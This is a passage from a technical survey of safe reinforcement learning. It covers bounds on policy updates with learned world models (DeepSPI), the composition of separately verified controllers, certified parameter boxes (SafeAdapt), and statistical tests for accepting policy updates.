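for every state and every action that $\pi$ can take, and if $\pi'$ can take exactly the same actions as $\pi$. With $C=1.01$, an action that the old policy chose half the time must stay between 49.5% and 50.5%. An action with a probability of 0.1% can rise only to 0.101%, so making it the choice in half of all cases takes at least 625 updates. The agent collects new data after each one, and the model has time to improve before the policy relies on it.

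Small steps don't prevent the agent from eventually finding the best policy. If the agent starts with a policy that gives every action some probability and always moves to the best policy in the neighbourhood, the policy's value never falls and converges to the optimum (Theorem 1). This holds for finite environments and assumes the agent knows exactly how much better or worse each action is than the current policy's average.

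### From model error to a bound on return

Theorem 2 brings in the learned model. Let $D$ be the largest probability ratio between the new policy $\bar\pi$ and the old policy $\pi_b$. If $D$ is less than $1/\gamma$, the new policy's return in the real environment $M$ differs from its return in the model $\bar M$ by at most

$$\big|\rho(\bar\pi,M)-\rho(\bar\pi,\bar M)\big|\ \le\ \mathrm{AEL}\cdot\frac{L_R/\gamma+K_V\,L_P}{1/D-\gamma}$$

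AEL is the average episode length under the old policy. $K_V$ limits how quickly the value can change from one latent state to another. The two losses, $L_R$ and $L_P$, are measured on data from the old policy, so the agent can calculate the bound before it tries the new policy.

The proof shows why the ratio matters. Let $g$ be the average difference between real and predicted values under the new policy, over the states that the old policy visits. This difference consists of the model's error in the current step, plus the difference at the next state, discounted by $\gamma$. Because the data come from the old policy, each action has to be reweighted by its probability ratio, which is at most $D$. This gives

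$$g\ \le\ D\,(L_R+\gamma K_V L_P)+\gamma D\,g$$

Solving for $g$ gives a finite bound if $\gamma D<1$, but the inequality does not constrain $g$ if $\gamma D\ge1$. The last part of the derivation uses the average error to bound the error at the start of an episode. Since one time step in every AEL is a restart, the error there is at most AEL times the average.

The next table shows this calculation for a discrete latent space with rewards between −1 and 1, where $K_V=2/(1-\gamma)$. Episodes last 100 steps on average, and both losses are 0.0001, far below any loss measured in the earlier experiments.

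| $\gamma$ | Limit $1/\gamma$ | Largest ratio $D$ | Bound on the gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.111 | 1.05 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1.0101 | 1 (same policy) | 201 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 1.0101 | 1.005 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 1.0101 | 1.009 | 1,861 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 1.0101 | 1.02 | none | 200 |

At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is uninformative even if the policy doesn't change. To get it down to 5 points with a ratio of 1.005, both losses would have to be around one in a million. If the latent space is smooth enough that each step of the model halves the distance between latent states, and $K_V$ is about 2, the bound for a ratio of 1.005 drops from 400 to 6. The real gap may be much smaller than the bound, which allows for the worst case at every step. Still, at the discount factors people normally use, the theorem is more useful for showing which quantities an agent should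 keep small than for calculating a certificate.

### The improvement guarantee

Theorem 3 applies the bound twice, once to the old policy and once to the new one:

$$\rho(\bar\pi,M)-\rho(\pi_b,M)\ \ge\ \rho(\bar\pi,\bar M)-\rho(\bar\pi_b,\bar M)-\zeta$$

$$\zeta=\mathrm{AEL}\cdot\Big(\frac{L_R}{\gamma}+K_V L_P\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{1/D-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

Here $\bar\pi_b$ is the old policy as it runs in the model. The real improvement is at least the predicted improvement minus $\zeta$. With $\gamma=0.9$, $D=1.05$ and 100-step episodes as before, but losses of only 0.00001, $\zeta$ is about 0.61. If the model predicts a gain of 1 point, the real gain is at least 0.39. If it predicts a gain of 0.2, the update could reduce performance by up to 0.41.

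Only a more accurate model solves this. Making the policy change smaller shrinks the predicted gain towards zero as $D$ approaches 1, but $\zeta$ only falls to 0.42 because the model may still misjudge both policies. A verifier that accepted only updates with a guaranteed gain would therefore reject most small ones, while the neighbourhood rules out large ones. If it accepted updates that might lose up to $\zeta$, the losses could add up.

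The losses also have to be estimated from data. For discrete latent spaces, the paper gives a version of the guarantee with a confidence level. Estimating $\zeta$ to within 0.5 at 95% confidence in this example takes about 220 billion transitions, according to the formula in the paper's proof.

Theorem 4 addresses the second failure. When the losses are small, two observations with the same latent state probably also have similar values under the new policy. In the same example, the values of two merged states differ by at most 0.5, except with a probability of about 3%. That probability is based on how often the *old* policy visits the states, so a state like $s_3$, which is dangerous because it is rare, can fall within the 3%.

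### The algorithm

DeepSPI, the algorithm based on these theorems, modifies PPO. PPO limits policy change through clipping, which discourages probability ratios outside the range $1\pm\epsilon$. Setting $\epsilon=C-1$ makes this range match the neighbourhood.

Earlier methods add the model's losses to the training objective as separate terms. This can defeat the clipping, because reducing those losses changes the encoder, and the policy acts on what the encoder produces. The action probabilities can then move a long way even though nothing changed the policy's own layers. DeepSPI instead subtracts the losses from the advantage $A(s,a)$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average:

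$$U(s,a,s')=A(s,a)-\alpha_R\,\ell_R(s,a)-\alpha_P\,\ell_P(s,a,s')$$

$\ell_R$ and $\ell_P$ are the reward and transition errors for a single step, and $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_P$ are small weights. PPO's clipping applies to the whole expression, so the objective no longer favors encoder updates that improve the model but push the policy out of range. In each cycle, the agent takes 8 steps in each of 128 parallel copies of the environment and uses the 1,024 resulting transitions to update the encoder, world model and policy together.

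The algorithm differs from the theory in two ways that matter for a verifier. Clipping removes an incentive but doesn't enforce a limit, and Theorem 3 assumes the encoder stays fixed during an update. The algorithm also never calculates $\zeta$ or rejects an update, so it can't yet serve as the acceptance test the learning loop needs.

### The maze

A small maze tests whether the algorithm avoids the second failure. The agent starts on the left and is sent at random to an upper corridor (80%) or a lower one (20%). Both corridors have five cells, and each move to the right earns 1 point. In the last cell of the upper corridor, moving up earns about 5.3 points instead of 1. In the last cell of the lower corridor, moving up loses about 47 points. The agent sees only an image of the maze and has at most 256 latent states.

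| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Always right | 4.8 |
| Up in both last cells | −1.1 |
| Up in the upper corridor, right in the lower | 8.0 |

An agent that merges the two last cells can score at most 4.8, which is what ordinary PPO scored. DeepSPI kept the cells apart and scored about 8. These medians of 10 runs are good evidence that DeepSPI can learn the distinction. They don't show how much of the gain came from the model losses, because DeepSPI also used much tighter clipping, while PPO apparently kept its default setting.

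### The Atari experiments and the ratio condition

The larger test used 57 Atari games, and each state consisted of four consecutive frames. To make the games less predictable, the simulator repeated the previous action 30% of the time. Delgrange and colleagues compared DeepSPI with PPO and with DeepMDP, which adds the same two losses to PPO as separate terms. Across eight runs per game, DeepSPI scored better overall than both. Its average transition loss was 0.14 lower than DeepMDP's (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), while the reward losses didn't differ significantly. Training DeepSPI took about an hour per run, compared with 17 minutes for PPO.

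A variant called DreamSPI improves the policy using only imagined runs in the learned model, which is closer to what Theorem 3 describes. It made progress in several games, but its median score was below those of the other methods.

The paper says that DeepSPI achieves its results while retaining theoretical guarantees. The settings in its appendix don't support this for the Atari runs:

| Experiment | $\gamma$ | Limit $1/\gamma$ | Ratio allowed by clipping |
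|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, DeepSPI | 0.99 | 1.0101 | 1.0101 |
| Atari, DeepSPI | 0.99 | 1.0101 | 1.1 |
| Atari, DreamSPI | 0.995 | 1.0050 | 1.1 |

The maze experiment is right at the limit that Theorems 2 to 4 set on policy change per update. In the Atari games, clipping allows a change of 10% per update, about ten times that limit. At a ratio of 1.1, the denominator $1/D-\gamma$ is negative and the bound doesn't exist. Allowing that ratio would require a discount factor below 0.909, and such an agent would look only about 11 steps ahead. A particular update could still meet the condition if its actual ratios happened to stay below 1.0101, but the algorithm doesn't ensure this. Theorem 1 does allow a ratio of 1.1, but it assumes exact knowledge of the advantages and doesn't account for the world model.

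The Atari results therefore show that the training method works well, but they give no evidence that an agent can learn this well when the guarantee applies. Repeating the experiments with clipping of 0.01 would show how much slower learning becomes.

### Specifications instead of returns

Even where it applies, Theorem 3 guarantees only that the expected return doesn't fall by more than a stated amount. A policy that collides in 39% of deliveries is a safe improvement on one that collides in 40%. A policy with more collisions can also count as one if it makes enough extra deliveries.

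To use the theorem for a logical specification, an engineer would first have to express the specification as a discounted reward. No such reward gives the right optimum for ordinary LTL in every environment, but a reward machine can represent some discounted versions of LTL exactly. The world model would then have to track the automaton's state and preserve the labels, as the 2021 latent models do and Deep SPI's world model doesn't. A certificate would also need an absolute threshold, such as a collision probability below 5%, not just a comparison with the previous policy. The proof of Theorem 2 adapts an earlier bound for tasks of the form "reach the goal and avoid collisions", which supports the method for combining separately verified policies in the next section.

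Both losses are averages, so either can be low even when the model predicts rare events badly. The bound accounts for this by multiplying the loss by large factors, which is why it quickly becomes useless.

### When the environment changes

All the theorems compare two policies in one fixed environment. Suppose forklifts start using the main corridor after the agent has measured its losses. The policy hasn't changed, so $D=1$, but the old losses no longer describe the model's error, and the bound can be wrong by any amount. The ratio limits how far the agent's behaviour can move from the data, but not how far the environment can change.

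DeepSPI measures its losses on new data in every cycle, so the measured transition loss should rise soon after the forklifts appear, which could serve as a warning. Delgrange suggests using such error estimates to decide how far ahead an agent may plan with its model. But a batch of 1,024 transitions is far too small to certify a new bound.

The guarantee also compares the new policy with the old one, which may now be dangerous itself. And the limit that protects the agent from errors in its model slows its response. With a ratio of 1.01, each update can raise an action's probability by at most 1%. If the robot now needs to take a detour that it previously chose 0.1% of the time, raising that probability to 50% takes at least 625 updates, or 640,000 transitions at DeepSPI's batch size.

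## Joining separately verified policies into one controller

A single policy for the whole warehouse can only learn a detour gradually. If the robot has one policy for the main corridor and another for the detour, each with its own certificate, a planner can switch between them as soon as the corridor becomes worse. Each certificate specifies where a policy may start, what it guarantees along the way and, if the policy has a goal, where it ends. A synthesis algorithm then constructs the rule that chooses among the policies. If a change affects only one part of the warehouse, engineers may need to redo only the proof for that part.

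### Simple programs with invariants

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) presented an early form of this idea in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a trained neural network that controls a physical system, such as a pendulum that must stay upright. They then search for a much simpler program that imitates the network, because existing verifiers couldn't prove that such a network stays safe forever. For one pendulum task, the program sets the control to $-12.05\,\eta-5.87\,\omega$, where $\eta$ is the pendulum's angle and $\omega$ its angular velocity.

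To prove the program safe, a solver looks for an invariant, which is a set of safe states that the program never leaves. A polynomial $E$ defines this set as the states with $E(s)\le0$, and it must meet three conditions:

- $E(s)>0$ in every unsafe state.
- $E(s)\le0$ in every start state.
- $E(s')\le E(s)$ whenever the program takes the system from $s$ to $s'$ in one step.

Since $E$ never increases during a run, a run that starts at or below zero can never reach an unsafe state.

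If no single program works for all start states, the algorithm combines several:

1. Pick a start state that no invariant covers yet. This state is the counterexample.
2. Search for a program and an invariant for the start states around it.
3. If the proof fails, halve the size of this region and try again.
4. If it succeeds, keep the program and its invariant, and return to step 1 until the invariants cover every start state.

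Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with an oscillator that has position $x$, velocity $y$ and control $a$:

$$\dot x=y,\qquad \dot y=-0.6y-x-x^3+a$$

It starts with $x$ between −2.5 and 2.5 and $y$ between −2 and 2, and both must stay between −5 and 5. From a first sample near the centre, the algorithm found the program $P_1=0.39x-1.41y$ and an invariant $E_1\le0$. The start state (2.249, 2) was outside this invariant, so the algorithm added $P_2=0.88x-2.34y$ with an invariant $E_2\le0$. Substituting some start states into the two published polynomials shows why the controller needs both programs:

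| Start state $(x,y)$ | $E_1$ | $E_2$ | Program used |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.46, −0.36) | −665 | −611 | $P_1$ |
| (2.249, 2) | 1,129 | −164 | $P_2$ |
| (−2.5, 2) | −62 | 105 | $P_1$ |

The combined controller uses $P_1$ in the first invariant, where $E_1\le0$, and $P_2$ in the rest of the second invariant. A run under $P_2$ may enter the first invariant, where $P_1$ takes over and keeps the system there. The system therefore never leaves the union of the two invariants. The algorithm may run forever on some problems, because the regions in step 3 can shrink indefinitely.

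The neural network stays in use, with the programs as its post-shield. The programs override the network's action only if the predicted next state lies outside the invariants.

### Cheaper than retraining, but not local

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 15 control problems with 2 to 18 variables, using 1,000 simulated runs for each. Without a shield, the networks violated the safety condition in eight of the problems, up to 371 times. The shields prevented every violation. One program was enough in 11 problems, and the others needed two to four. The shield increased running time by 2% to 21%, and by less than 10% in all but one problem. The shielded networks performed better than the programs alone. When balancing a pole on a cart, for example, the system settled after an average of 681 steps with the shielded network, compared with 1,913 with the program alone.

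They then changed four environments and built a new shield for each, without retraining the network:

| Change | Violations in 1,000 runs without a shield | Time to build the new shield |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on cart 15 cm longer | 3 | 239 s |
| Pendulum 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s |
| Pendulum 15 cm longer | 76 | 483 s |
| New obstacle for a self-driving car | 203 | 392 s |

The new shields again prevented every violation. Training one of these networks took at least 1,500 seconds, so replacing the shield was clearly faster than retraining. Although the method divides the start states among programs, the same equations of motion apply to all of them. A heavier pendulum moves differently in every state, so all the old invariants still need new proofs.

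Someone also has to supply the new equations. The model can include disturbances within fixed bounds. Zhu and colleagues propose estimating these by fitting a normal distribution to data. But a normal distribution is unbounded, so the proof would hold only while the disturbances stay within the chosen bounds.

### A planner over a map of rooms

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) divides the environment into rooms. Engineers supply a map of the rooms and the doors between them. They don't know the dynamics inside each room but can simulate them. For every room and exit, the agent learns a policy that leaves through that exit while avoiding collisions. It also learns a latent model of the room, with the kind of error bound described in the previous section. Whenever the agent enters a room, a planner chooses an exit, and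 the agent follows the policy for that exit.

The planner has to remember which door the robot came through, because a policy that is safe from one door may lead into danger from another. To find the best planner, the algorithm solves a small MDP in which each state is a door and a direction of travel, and each action is a choice of exit. The probability that an action succeeds is set to the room policy's discounted value,

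$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,j}\cdot\mathbf 1\{\text{the robot leaves safely through the chosen exit}\}\big]$$

where $j$ is the number of steps spent in the room and $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The remaining probability leads to a failure state. Values multiply along a route, since $\gamma^3$ for one room and $\gamma^3$ for the next give $\gamma^6$ for both. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the small MDP therefore gives the same value as the full environment if the room values are exact. Its size depends only on the map. Nine rooms in a 3 × 3 grid have 12 connecting doors, which give 24 states plus the failure state, however complicated the rooms are.

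Suppose a warehouse robot can reach the packing area by two routes:

| Route | Value of each part | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor, then shelves | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Side aisle, then shelves | 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.63 |

The value for the shelves differs because the robot enters through a different door. If forklifts start using the corridor and its value drops to 0.6, the first route's value falls to 0.48, and the planner switches to the side aisle. The policies for the side aisle and the shelves don't need retraining.

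### From room errors to an error for the whole task

The agent trains in each room separately, from start positions spread across the room. Under the planner, it enters only through certain doors and may visit a different mix of states. The average error measured in training may then no longer apply. The main theorem of Delgrange and colleagues accounts for this:

$$|V-\bar V|\ \le\ \frac{L_I+K\;\mathbb{E}\big[L_P^{R,d}\big]}{\xi_{\text{reset}}\,(1-\gamma)}$$

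$V$ is the controller's real value and $\bar V$ is the value predicted by the latent models. $L_P^{R,d}$ is the transition loss for room $R$ and exit $d$, averaged over the rooms and exits the controller uses. $L_I$ is the error in predicting the state in which the robot enters a room, and $1/\xi_{\text{reset}}$ is the average episode length. The constant $K$ accounts for the difference between training and operation. The theorem requires the training runs in each room to cover every state the combined controller keeps visiting there.

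If all the losses approach zero, so does the gap between the real and predicted values. Engineers can therefore improve the prediction for the whole task by improving each room's model separately. However, $K$ may be very large, because its formula contains the largest ratio between entry probabilities in training and in operation, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and only 100 states, this factor is about 14,000.

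The theorem shows how room guarantees combine, but the measured losses were also far too high for it to guarantee anything about the chance of success in these experiments. At 95% confidence, the reported bounds on the losses were between 0.48 and 0.78 in a grid world and between 0.32 and 0.48 in the video game Doom. With a discount factor of 0.99, even a single room's error bound is at least 32, although the value being estimated must be between 0 and 1.

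### Results in the grid world and Doom

In both environments, the agent had to reach a distant goal while avoiding moving opponents. In the grid world, it started with nine rooms of 20 × 20 cells. In Doom, it had eight rooms and saw the game as images. Delgrange and colleagues trained only four policies per environment, one for each direction, and used them in every room. They then added rooms and opponents without retraining:

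| Environment | Goal reached | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 opponents | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 14 opponents | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 20 opponents | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

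Both values are discounted, so they are lower than the success rates. An ordinary DQN agent struggled to learn the nine-room task at all, even with extra rewards for moving towards the goal. Dividing the task clearly helped, at least up to 25 rooms.

The Doom predictions were good, but those for the grid world were often far off. Delgrange and colleagues call them consistent because they lie between the observed value and the success rate, which is a very loose test. In the case with three lives, the observed value of 0.010 and the 70% success rate correspond to trips of about 420 steps, while the predicted value of 0.434 corresponds to about 50 steps at the same success rate. A planner that relied on this prediction could choose a much slower route than predicted.

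### Finitely many proofs for an endless task

A delivery robot has to repeat its round indefinitely. Wang and Zhu, in *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks*, handle such tasks by joining verified policies in a loop. Their method, VEL-∞, covers reach-avoid tasks, in which the agent must reach certain regions, in order or repeatedly, while avoiding others. The method needs the exact equations of motion and bounds on all disturbances.

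The algorithm first turns the task into a graph in which each node is a region and each edge is a subtask. For every subtask it tries, it does the following:

1. **Train.** A neural network learns to get from one region to the next.
2. **Simplify.** The algorithm replaces the network with a policy of the form $\pi(s,t)=W_t\,s+b_t$, which is linear in the state but has different coefficients at each time step.
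3. **Verify.** Starting with the set of all permitted start states, it computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, after two steps, and so on up to step $H$. All these sets must be safe, and the last one must lie inside the target region.
4. **Connect.** The last set becomes the start set for the next subtask.

The computed sets have to be slightly too large so that they are guaranteed to contain every possible state, and the excess grows over time. Splitting a long task into short subtasks limits this growth.

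The loop closes if the last policy ends inside the start set of the loop's first policy. Each new round then starts from a state that the proofs already cover, so by induction the agent can repeat the loop forever. In one example, an agent in a 3 × 3 grid of rooms must visit one room and then circle through four others without touching a wall. This takes six proofs, two to get onto the loop and four to go around it. The proofs guarantee liveness because each subtask finishes within a fixed number of steps, whereas a shield that only keeps the goal within reach does not guarantee it.

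Wang and Zhu tested VEL-∞ on eight tasks in six simulated environments, including driving a car back and forth across a valley and flying a quadrotor between three points. It produced verified controllers for all eight. It also needed fewer training steps than five other learning methods on every task except staying inside a region on a flat map. This comparison favours VEL-∞ somewhat, because VEL-∞ uses the exact equations for verification and the count of training steps leaves out the computation needed for the proofs. When Wang and Zhu lengthened the quadrotor's loop from three to six subtasks, the number of training steps grew linearly.

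### Changing one corridor

Suppose a robot repeats a round from the dock to the shelves, then to the packing area and back to the dock. Three policies have the following certificates, with distances measured from a marked spot at each stop:

| Policy | Verified start set | Verified end set |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: dock to shelves | within 20 cm | within 10 cm |
| Aisle: shelves to packing | within 10 cm | within 8 cm |
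| Return: packing to dock | within 8 cm | within 12 cm |

The loop closes because 12 cm is less than 20 cm. Then the corridor gets a new, more slippery floor. The corridor policy needs a new proof with the new equations. If it fails, the policy needs retraining. How many other certificates survive depends on where the corridor policy now ends:

| New result | Proofs to redo | Proofs that survive |
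|---|---|---|
| Corridor ends within 9 cm | corridor | aisle, return |
| Corridor ends within 15 cm, aisle still ends within 8 cm | corridor, aisle | return |
| Corridor ends within 15 cm, aisle now ends within 11 cm | corridor, aisle, return | none |

In the last case, the loop still closes if the return policy ends within 20 cm of the spot at the dock.

A local change can spread because VEL-∞ makes each start set exactly as large as the previous end set. This keeps the proofs easy but leaves no margin. Engineers could verify the aisle policy from 20 cm at the outset, so that a less precise corridor policy wouldn't affect it, but the proof would be harder and might not succeed.

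With the room-based planner, the same change has different effects:

| Component | After the corridor changes |
|---|---|
| Corridor model, policies and error bounds | Recompute |
| Models and policies for other rooms | Keep, if the training runs still cover the states the robot visits |
| Predicted entry states for neighbouring rooms | Estimate again |
| Planner | Recompute, which is cheap |
| Error bound for the whole task | Recompute, because the robot may now use different rooms |

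This assumes that each room has its own model. In the experiments, all rooms shared one model per direction, which reduced training but means that a change in one room would affect the error bound for every room.

### Where composition fails

The most direct failure occurs when a policy ends outside the start set verified for the next one. Neither certificate then covers what happens next, even if both are correct. In the nine-room example, the neural network trained for the last leg of the loop hit a wall instead of reaching the next start set. Wang and Zhu could close the loop only with the verified linear policy. If no policy can reach the next start set, engineers have to enlarge that set or choose another route.

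With learned room models, the gap may be harder to notice. Suppose the robot trained in the shelf area with at most one forklift nearby, but forklifts now follow it in from the corridor in pairs. The shelf area itself hasn't changed, but the error bound for its model no longer applies. The Doom experiments had a similar problem. The policies and models came from training with eight opponents, and the success rate fell from 89% to 39% with twenty.

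Delgrange and colleagues point out that a shield may also invalidate a certified room policy's guarantees if it overrides the policy, because the robot then no longer behaves as it did when the errors were measured. The engineers would have to certify the policy and shield together.

Some changes affect every part at once. If the robot's brakes wear out, all the certificates that depend on braking fail, and dividing the warehouse into rooms saves no verification work. Other problems build up across parts. Suppose each policy can use up to 30% of the battery and the robot recharges only after four of them. Together the policies can use 120% of the battery, even though each may have a valid proof that it reaches its target without a collision. The start and end sets must therefore include the battery charge as well as the robot's position.

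## Certifying, testing and rejecting policy updates

When a robot retrains its corridor policy for a new floor, it needs a way to determine whether the new version may replace the old one. One approach is to prove beforehand that a whole region of policies is safe and let the agent learn only within that region. The other is to let the agent learn freely, then test the resulting policy and reject it if there isn't enough evidence that it is safe.

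### A box of safe parameters

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, take the first approach. The behaviour of a neural network depends on its parameters, the thousands of numbers that training adjusts. Their method, SafeAdapt, finds a range for each parameter so that every combination of values within the ranges gives a safe policy. A shield overrides unsafe actions while the robot runs, whereas SafeAdapt keeps the network itself from preferring them. It has three steps:

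1. **Label unsafe actions.** Engineers write a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step, such as moving towards a hole from the square beside it. The program applies this rule to every state and lists the safe actions wherever at least one action is unsafe.
2. **Certify a box.** Starting from a policy that is already safe, the program looks for the largest box of parameters around it in which every policy prefers a safe action in every listed state.
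3. **Clip each update.** The agent learns the new task with PPO. After each gradient step, the program moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest end. If a weight may lie between 0.45 and 0.55 and the step takes it to 0.58, the program sets it to 0.55.

The second step uses interval bound propagation, which bounds how far the network's outputs can move when its parameters vary within their ranges. If a unit multiplies an input of 2 by a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, its output lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If the next unit multiplies that by a weight between 2.9 and 3.1, the result lies between 2.32 and 3.72. At the last layer, this gives lower and upper bounds on each action's score. The calculation ignores dependencies between the intervals, so in deeper networks the bounds become wider than necessary and the certified box shrinks.

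Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) introduced such regions for classifiers and language models in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. Their guarantee holds for any new data and any training method because it depends only on the final parameters. A box containing only the current parameters also meets the definition but prohibits all learning, so the program searches for the largest box. Even a large box may leave little room in the directions that matter for the new task.

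To protect several tasks, the program can keep the parameters inside every task's box at once. If the first task allows a weight between 0.4 and 0.8 and the second allows 0.55 to 0.95, the weight must stay between 0.55 and 0.8. Each additional task can only reduce the space left for learning.

### Why k/(k+1) is enough

The program has to check that the most likely action is safe, but "most likely" jumps abruptly from one action to another, which makes it hard to optimise. SafeAdapt instead uses the total probability of the safe actions, which changes smoothly. If a state has $k$ safe actions, the threshold for this total is

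$$\sum_{a\ \text{safe}}\pi(a\mid s)\;>\;\frac{k}{k+1}$$

Dividing both sides by $k$ shows that the safe actions have an average probability above $1/(k+1)$, so at least one of them exceeds $1/(k+1)$. The unsafe actions have the remaining probability in total, which is less than $1/(k+1)$, so each of them is below that value. The most likely action is therefore safe.

No lower threshold would work in general. With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. If each safe action has probability 0.33 and an unsafe one has 0.34, the safe actions total 0.66, just under the threshold, and the unsafe action is the most likely.

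The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the only safe action has a probability of 25% and each of four unsafe actions has 18.75%, the most likely action is safe, although the total probability of safe actions is far below the required 50%. Anisimov and colleagues also show that raising this total can make a policy worse if it stays below the threshold. If two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe action has 0.40, the most likely action is safe. Changing these to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39 raises the safe total from 0.60 to 0.61 but makes the unsafe action the most likely. The program must therefore enforce the threshold, not just increase the total.

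The proof covers only an agent that always takes its most likely action. During training, PPO samples actions according to their probabilities, so an agent inside the certified box can still choose an unsafe one. Safe exploration therefore still requires a shield.

Every listed state must also have at least one safe action. The foot of the ramp in the earlier warehouse example has none, because both turns can end in a collision. Anisimov and colleagues suggest, as future work, deriving the labels from a synthesised shield. The shield would mark "take the ramp" as unsafe two moves earlier, and the program could then leave out the states that follow that action.

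### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

The SafeAdapt experiments use two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a lake without falling into holes in the ice, and the new task has the holes in different places. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones, and the new task moves the apples. The experiments compare SafeAdapt with plain fine-tuning, which continues PPO on the new task without restrictions, and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC). EWC adds a penalty for changing parameters that mattered for the old task, but a strong enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

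The table gives averages over 10 training runs. "Safe states" is the share of listed states in which the most likely action is safe.

| Environment and method | Safe states, old task | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, no update | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
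| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, no update | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Poisoned Apple, fine-tuning | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt, EWC and fine-tuning all learned the new task, but only SafeAdapt stayed safe on the old one. A few bad states can cause accidents in most episodes if they lie on the agent's path. In Poisoned Apple, the bad states were off the path, so fine-tuning caused no accidents despite its lower score. The comparison with EWC is less conclusive because both environments used the same penalty strength, and a stronger penalty might have preserved more of the old behavior.

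SafeAdapt's reward of 0.90 on the old Frozen Lake task means that in one run out of ten, the agent avoided every hole but no longer reached the goal. The certificate covers safety but not liveness. On an 8 × 8 lake, SafeAdapt stayed fully safe on the old task but learned the new one in only 88% of runs. Plain fine-tuning and EWC always learned the new task, but were then safe in only 49% and 79% of the listed states, respectively.

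### The old proof on the new task

The theorem establishes safety only on the old task. The unchanged policy in Poisoned Apple had a perfect certificate, but its reward of −0.04 on the new task suggests it ate a poisoned apple there. The adapted agents did well on the new tasks because PPO had learned to avoid the new hazards, not because of the proof.

A certificate for the old task can even rule out safe behaviour on the new one. Suppose that at a warehouse junction, turning left leads into forklift traffic and turning right leads to a clear aisle, so every policy in the certified box turns right. If the two lanes are then swapped and the robot's sensors can't distinguish the two layouts, every policy in the box turns into the traffic.

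This conflict does not arise in the experiments. In Frozen Lake, the network's input includes the number of the current task, and in Poisoned Apple it shows where the apples are, so the network can treat old and new situations differently. SafeAdapt therefore suits a warehouse that alternates between a day layout and a night layout. If the old layout never returns, preserving its safety rules only restricts learning.

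To get a certificate for the new layout, engineers would have to label its unsafe actions and build a second box. Every policy in the box must be safe, including the one at its centre, so the agent first has to find a policy that is safe in the new layout, either in a simulator or behind a shield.

### Testing a finished candidate

The second approach runs the old policy and the candidate from the same starting conditions and compares the outcomes, without looking inside the network. For each pair of trials, the difference is +1 if only the candidate succeeded, −1 if only the old policy did, and 0 if they had the same result.

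Suppose an engineer will accept a candidate if its success rate is at most 2 percentage points below the old policy's, and wants 95% confidence in this. In $n$ pairs, the two policies never disagree. If the old policy alone succeeded in 2% of all cases or more, the chance of such a record would be at most $0.98^n$, so the test needs

$$0.98^n\le0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln0.98}\approx148.3$$

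That is 149 pairs. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each difference lies between −1 and 1. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it requires

$$e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}\le0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{2\ln20}{0.02^2}\approx14{,}979$$

Hoeffding's inequality needs about 100 times as many pairs as the paired test to reach the same conclusion, because it has to allow for policies that disagree constantly in both directions, even when the data contain no disagreements. The paired test's advantage shrinks as disagreements appear. It needs 236 pairs if the old policy succeeds where the candidate fails on one pair and the reverse never happens.

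Even the paired test needs a lot of data when accidents are rare. Showing that a candidate adds fewer than one collision per 100,000 deliveries takes about 300,000 pairs without a disagreement.

### A gate that accepts nothing

*When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) examines how such tests affect an agent that keeps learning. Its acceptance rule, or gate, requires a candidate policy to improve success on the newest task by at least 5 points and to lose no more than 5 points on any earlier task. The gate accepts the candidate if the lower confidence bounds meet all these limits, rejects it if any upper bound falls short of its limit, and otherwise keeps the old policy for lack of evidence.

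They tested it in a simple simulator where a robot pushes objects a set distance with a single action. Some objects slide more easily than others, and each of ten objects is a separate task. Two tasks are there from the start and the other eight arrive one at a time, which gives 256 updates over 32 random seeds. To compare the gates fairly, they gave each one the same stream of candidates:

| Test | 200 episodes per stage | 2,000 episodes | 20,000 episodes |
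|---|---|---|---|
| Range-based (Hoeffding) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Variance-based (empirical Bernstein) | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| Paired | 0% | 31.6% | 89% |

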